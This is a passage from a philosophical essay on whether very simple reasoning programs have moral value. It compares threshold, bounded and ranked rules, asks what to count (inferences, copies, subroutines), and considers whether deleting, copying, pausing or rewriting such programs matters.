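A threshold avoids the problem of the thousand persons by giving each program no value. Philosophers who discuss moral standing use the word "threshold" a little differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on a *threshold* conception, everyone with the relevant capacity has the same standing, however well or often they use it. On a *scalar* conception, standing rises with the capacity.

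If the relevant capacity were the ability to reason, a threshold conception would give programs far more standing than the proportional rule would. Any program that reasoned at all would have the same standing as a person, so a trillion of them would count as a trillion persons. To exclude these programs, the threshold has to be higher, perhaps at the ability to judge whether one's ends are worth pursuing. But Richard Arneson describes a being that can set only a few ends in its life and choose only between two or three simple alternatives. It is hard to see why this being should have the full standing of a person while a slightly simpler one has much less or none.

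Scalar conceptions avoid the jump, but they give people unequal standing. If intelligence determined standing, a more intelligent person would have a stronger right not to be killed than a less intelligent one. The proportional rule has the same problem, since a person at s = 1.1 would count for more than a person at s = 0.9.

The threshold also looks arbitrary if we imagine improving the exclusion program one line at a time until it can do everything a person can. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, discuss a similar series for consciousness. They find it implausible that a conscious subject would always appear at an exact moment, because even freezing water and snapping beams go through intermediate states. If value jumped from zero to a thousandth of a person's at s = 0.001, a single extra line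 of code could be enough to cause the jump.

A defender can remove the jump by letting value rise gradually from zero, so that a program at s = 0.0011 is worth only 0.0001. The position of the line is still arbitrary, but a small mistake about it matters less.

### Bounded and ranked value

A simple bounded rule is

total = 0.5 × x/(x + 0.5),

where x is what the programs would be worth on the proportional rule. When x is small, the total is almost equal to x, but it never reaches 0.5. For the trillion programs, x is 1,000 and the total is 0.49975. A second trillion would add only about 0.0001 of a person. Deleting 999 billion of the first trillion would lose only a third of their value, although it would destroy 99.9% of the programs.

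The rule also makes each program's value depend on how many others there are. The first is worth about four million times as much as the one after the trillionth, although both do exactly the same thing. This is easier to accept for copies of one short program than for people.

A ranked rule puts the two kinds of value on different levels. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two versions. One good is *strongly* superior to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. It is *weakly* superior if some sufficiently large amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. If persons are strongly superior to exclusion programs, one person outweighs any number of programs, although each extra program is still a slight improvement.

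The main difficulty for ranked rules comes from sequences of small steps. If a series of reasoners starts with a person and each has 10% less s than the one before, s falls below one billionth after 197 steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first kind in such a series is strongly or weakly superior to the last, some kind must be weakly superior to the next. So somewhere in the series, some number of reasoners of one kind, perhaps a hundred, outweighs any number of reasoners that are only 10% less sophisticated.

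This is a real drawback, but it does not refute the ranking. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* points out that enough of each item in a sequence may outweigh one of the next, even if no number of the items at one end could outweigh one at the other. In the example, three of the simpler reasoners might outweigh one of the slightly better ones, even though no number of them could outweigh a hundred of the better ones.

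The bounded total here is less than the value of one person, so the bounded rule also implies that the programs can never outweigh someone. Knutsson notes that some philosophers would not count such cases as "lexicality", the strict kind of ranking. The bounded rule and a strict ranking differ in practice when there is risk. Suppose we can either keep the trillion programs running or take a 40% chance of saving one person. Under the bounded rule, keeping the programs running is better, by 0.49975 to 0.4. Under a strict ranking, the chance of saving the person is better, and would be even if it were one in a trillion. Almost any use of electricity or a programmer's time could give somebody a slight chance of some benefit, so value ranked strictly below every human interest would almost never affect a decision.

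We can also deny that enough simple programs would outweigh a person without ranking the values themselves. Many ethicists would save one life rather than prevent any number of lost fingers, but would prevent enough lost arms rather than save one life. On their view, as Kowalczyk (2024) describes it in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, harms add up only when they are close enough in size. A person's death and the end of an exclusion program are very far apart, so on this view we should save the person regardless of the number of programs. But the view applies to programs only if they can be harmed, and a program might make valuable inferences without being able to be harmed.

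### What to count

The example assumed an obvious way to count the programs. Suppose that 1,000 computers each run one copy of the exclusion program, and each copy has drawn a billion conclusions. Half the copies are written in one programming language and half in another.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Inferences | 1 trillion |
| Running copies | 1,000 |
| Distinct programs | 2 |
| Kinds of capacity | 1 |

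Someone who values acts of reasoning should count inferences, whereas someone who thinks reasoners have moral standing should count copies of a program. Counting distinct programs makes sense if variety matters. Counting kinds of capacity makes sense only if the mere existence of a capacity such as reasoning by exclusion makes the world better, and that capacity existed before computers did.

Whatever unit we choose, we have to use it for people as well. If an *inference* by a person has s = 1 and an inference by the program has s = one billionth, then a trillion of the program's inferences are worth 1,000 human ones. Someone who draws one conclusion a second would match that in about 17 minutes. The original example arrived at a thousand persons only because it compared programs with whole people instead of comparing inferences with inferences.

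Copies can also be hard to tell apart. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?* (2025), Shiller points out that the computers running large language models often interweave the calculations for many answers. Even if such calculations would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to say about them when they are mixed. The exclusion program is an easier case. One processor could work on a thousand lists in turn, deleting a letter from each, but each list would still respond only to its own messages, so there would be a thousand inferences on one machine.

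### Programs inside programs

Programmers usually build large programs from *subroutines*, short pieces of code that each do one job. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik suggests thinking of a subroutine as a small agent with a very simple goal, such as sorting a list. He introduced the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of larger systems that might suffer to some degree. He is undecided about how much they matter, and he feels little concern for present-day software. But if simple code has any value, it is unclear whether to count the parts, the whole, or both.

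Leaving aside whether its digits stand for anything, a program that solves sudoku puzzles by exclusion starts with nine possible digits for each empty square and deletes eight of them. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty squares, so the program completes 51 exclusions, one for each square, which together make up one solution.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers several ways to handle such cases. Counting only the largest system would ignore the 51 exclusions, as counting only a country would ignore its citizens, while counting only the smallest systems would ignore anything new in the whole. Counting every combination of parts is unworkable because the 51 exclusions form over two quadrillion different groups. If each were worth a billionth of a person, solving one sudoku would be worth over two million people.

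We also can't just count the subroutines that the programmer wrote, because a program's value should not depend on how its code is arranged. The software that prepares code for a computer sometimes copies a subroutine's instructions directly into the program that uses it. The separate subroutine then disappears, but the computer does the same work.

Tomasik finds some promise in "templates", which describe a process and pick out the smallest systems that carry it out. He worries that a broad view of sentience would need an enormous number of them. This is less of a problem for minimal reasoning because its definition already provides a template. This template counts 51 exclusions in the sudoku and leaves out the groups. But this also means that 51 exclusions in one puzzle count for no more than 51 unrelated ones. Hurka would reject this because he values organisation.

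A definition based on representation also avoids another of Tomasik's worries. If trying to do something is enough to have a preference, two electrons that repel each other seem to prefer being further apart, and there are far more electrons than programs. But an electron does not combine pieces of information to reach a conclusion, so it is not a minimal reasoner.

### Repeating an inference

Running the same program on the same messages a million times produces the same inference a million times. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one, torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, when an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. In an infinite universe such a copy almost certainly would exist, so nobody could ever cause any additional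 pain.

The comparison with torture is hard to apply to inferences, because each pain is bad for whoever feels it, while a repeated inference may not be good for anyone. But the point about an infinite universe still applies. If only the first instance of an inference had value, human reasoning in such a universe would add none, since somebody elsewhere would almost certainly have reasoned the same way. Defenders of minimal reasoning who also value human reasoning should therefore accept that repetition adds some value.

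Each further instance of reasoning could add less value than the last, which would be a version of the bounded rule. But the infinite universe is a problem for that too. If the bound covers everything that exists, distant reasoners have already used it up, and if it covers only the Earth, we need to explain why it should stop there.

Bostrom also asks when one computer becomes two. He imagines slicing all its wires lengthwise, insulating the halves from each other and then moving them apart. The important change happens when the insulation goes in, because only then can each half respond to different inputs. By this standard, two copies of the exclusion program are running if one could receive "not A" while the other received "not B". Bostrom argues that in some cases with unreliable parts there can be a fraction of an additional experience. If there can also be fractions of an inference,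 we could easily include them in a total, but it would be strange to owe something to a fraction of a program.

### Small probabilities and vast numbers

Someone who thinks minimal reasoning is very unlikely to have any value may still worry about how many programs there could be. Suppose there is one chance in a million that each program is worth a billionth of a person. A trillion programs would then have a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1,000 persons, which is an expected value of 0.001 persons. For a million trillion programs, the expected value would be 1,000 persons. However small the probability is, enough programs will make up for it. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it worth acting on even a small chance that God exists.

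One answer is to ignore extremely small probabilities, as people do when they cross a road. This usually has a serious drawback, because small risks accumulate. Someone who ignores a million independent risks of one in two million is ignoring a combined risk of 39%. But the chances that each program has value are not independent. If minimal reasoning is worthless, it is worthless in every program, so running more of them does not raise the chance that any of them has value. Ignoring the probability is therefore more defensible here than usual, though any cut-off will still be arbitrary.

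Putting a bound on the programs' total value also blocks the argument. If the programs together can never be worth more than half a person, a one-in-a-million chance that they have value counts for at most half a millionth of a person. But this works only for someone who is certain of the bounded rule. If they give the proportional rule even a small probability and average over both rules, a large enough number of programs will again dominate the result.

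Ranked rules face a more technical difficulty. Larry Temkin argued that if a value ordering allows chances of small improvements to compensate for risks of small losses, then, given some other common assumptions, it must also allow them to compensate for risks of huge losses. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) find a mistake in his argument but offer a better proof in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*. So anyone who insists that no chance of a small gain can justify risking a person's life has to give up one of these assumptions.

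Another reply is that nobody knows whether running more programs would be good or bad. Tomasik considers an algorithm that finds the shortest route between two places. It nearly always succeeds, which seems good for it, but for most of its running time it has not yet succeeded, which seems bad. If value and disvalue were equally likely and equally large, they would cancel out, but even a slight imbalance would grow with the number of programs. And if valid reasoning is good in itself, it is not obvious why the exclusion program's reasoning would be as likely to be bad as good.

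Caution can count for or against giving simple programs the benefit of the doubt. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate the problem with a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. Saving your neighbour could be the cautious choice, but so could saving the ants, in case their suffering would be greater. The same problem arises if keeping programs running uses resources that could help people.

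The best reason not to act on these calculations is probably that their inputs are made up, and multiplying a made-up number by a huge one does not make it better supported. We have some evidence about which insects respond to injury as if it hurt, but no comparable evidence that the program's s is a billionth rather than a trillionth or zero.

### Promoting reasoning and respecting reasoners

What we should do also depends on whether the right response to the value is to promote it, as Bradley's Mooreans hold, or to respect it, as his Kantians do. Respect rules out destroying or misusing things that have the value, but it does not require creating more of them.

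If reasoning is to be promoted, anyone with an idle laptop has a slight reason to leave the exclusion program running overnight. Under the proportional rule, the best program to run is the one with the most value per unit of computing. A robot program with a thousand times the s of the exclusion program would be a better choice if it needed only a hundred times the computing. Under the threshold rule, there is no reason to run either program if both are below the threshold. Under the bounded rule, the first few billion copies provide most of the benefit. Under the ranked rule, running any number of copies is worthwhile only if people lose nothing by it.

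If we should respect reasoners, our reasons not to destroy or interfere with them could still be very weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions several ways of understanding lower standing: the reasons might be weaker, there might be fewer kinds of them, or it might be permissible to do whatever is best overall as long as we count the being's good. Even a being with the lowest standing differs from a fingernail, which we can cut and throw away without justification. Needing the disk space might be enough to justify deleting the exclusion program.

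Misusing the program is harder to define. Using a person merely as a means involves disregarding her ends, but the program has none. The clearest candidate for misuse is changing the program's code so that it reasons badly. Sending it false messages makes it print false answers, but it still draws the right conclusion from what it receives. Using it to help a swindler is wrong because of the harm to the victims.

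### Deleting, copying, pausing and rewriting

One can promote the value in acts of reasoning or respect the value in the program itself, and these two responses often lead to different conclusions about ordinary things people do with programs.

| What someone does | If we should promote acts of reasoning | If we should respect the program |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the program | Loses only the inferences it would still have made | Destroys something that has a claim on us |
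| Copies it | Adds nothing until the copy runs | Does the original no harm, but creates another program with a claim |
| Pauses it | Loses the inferences it would have made meanwhile | Probably does no wrong if the program can resume |
| Rewrites it | Is good if the new version reasons more or better | May destroy the old program, even if the new one is better |

If the program itself has a claim, we need to know what the program is, which could be the running process. Tomasik describes how an operating system may stop a process before it finishes, which frustrates its goal in a very weak sense. But the exclusion program also ends when it succeeds, because it has nothing left to do after printing C, so a duty to keep the process in existence would require preventing it from ever completing its inference.

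The claim might instead belong to the file. Backup systems copy files every night and delete the old copies, so on this view they would routinely create and destroy claimants. We could avoid this by saying that all the copies are one program, which survives until someone deletes the last of them. Then keeping one copy on an unused disk would meet the duty, and we could delete the rest without wronging anyone.

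Pausing is the least worrying of the four actions. The exclusion program stops whenever it waits for a message, and nothing suggests that a longer wait is worse for it than a short one. But for someone who wants more inferences, pausing the program forever is as bad as deleting it.

Rewriting a program raises the hardest questions about identity. Renaming the list from "options" to "paths" changes the text but not the reasoning. Replacing every line with faster code may also leave the program's capacity unchanged. If the capacity is what matters, neither change destroys anything of value, but changing one word so that the program deletes the wrong letter might.

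### Copies and originals

If all the value is in the act of reasoning, any copy is as good as the original. Given the same messages, the copy compares the same letters, makes the same deletions and reaches the same conclusion, so its inference has every feature that could make the original's good. Which program existed first doesn't affect the quality of the reasoning. On this view, nothing of value is lost if someone deletes a program halfway through its list and another finishes the inference.

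The idea of promoting value does not by itself imply this. *Separateness of persons* describes an art lover who values each painting separately. The art lover may think it worth sacrificing one painting to save others, and still regret losing that one. Someone could value programs in the same way, and regret losing the original even after making a thousand copies. But they would then be valuing the program as an individual, and not only the inferences it makes.

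If the scent-tracking robot's states get their meaning from what it learned on earlier runs, a copy of its memory would preserve the connections that this learning produced, and so perhaps the meaning as well. A duplicate that arose by chance would have no such history, and it might take the right path at every fork without making any inferences.
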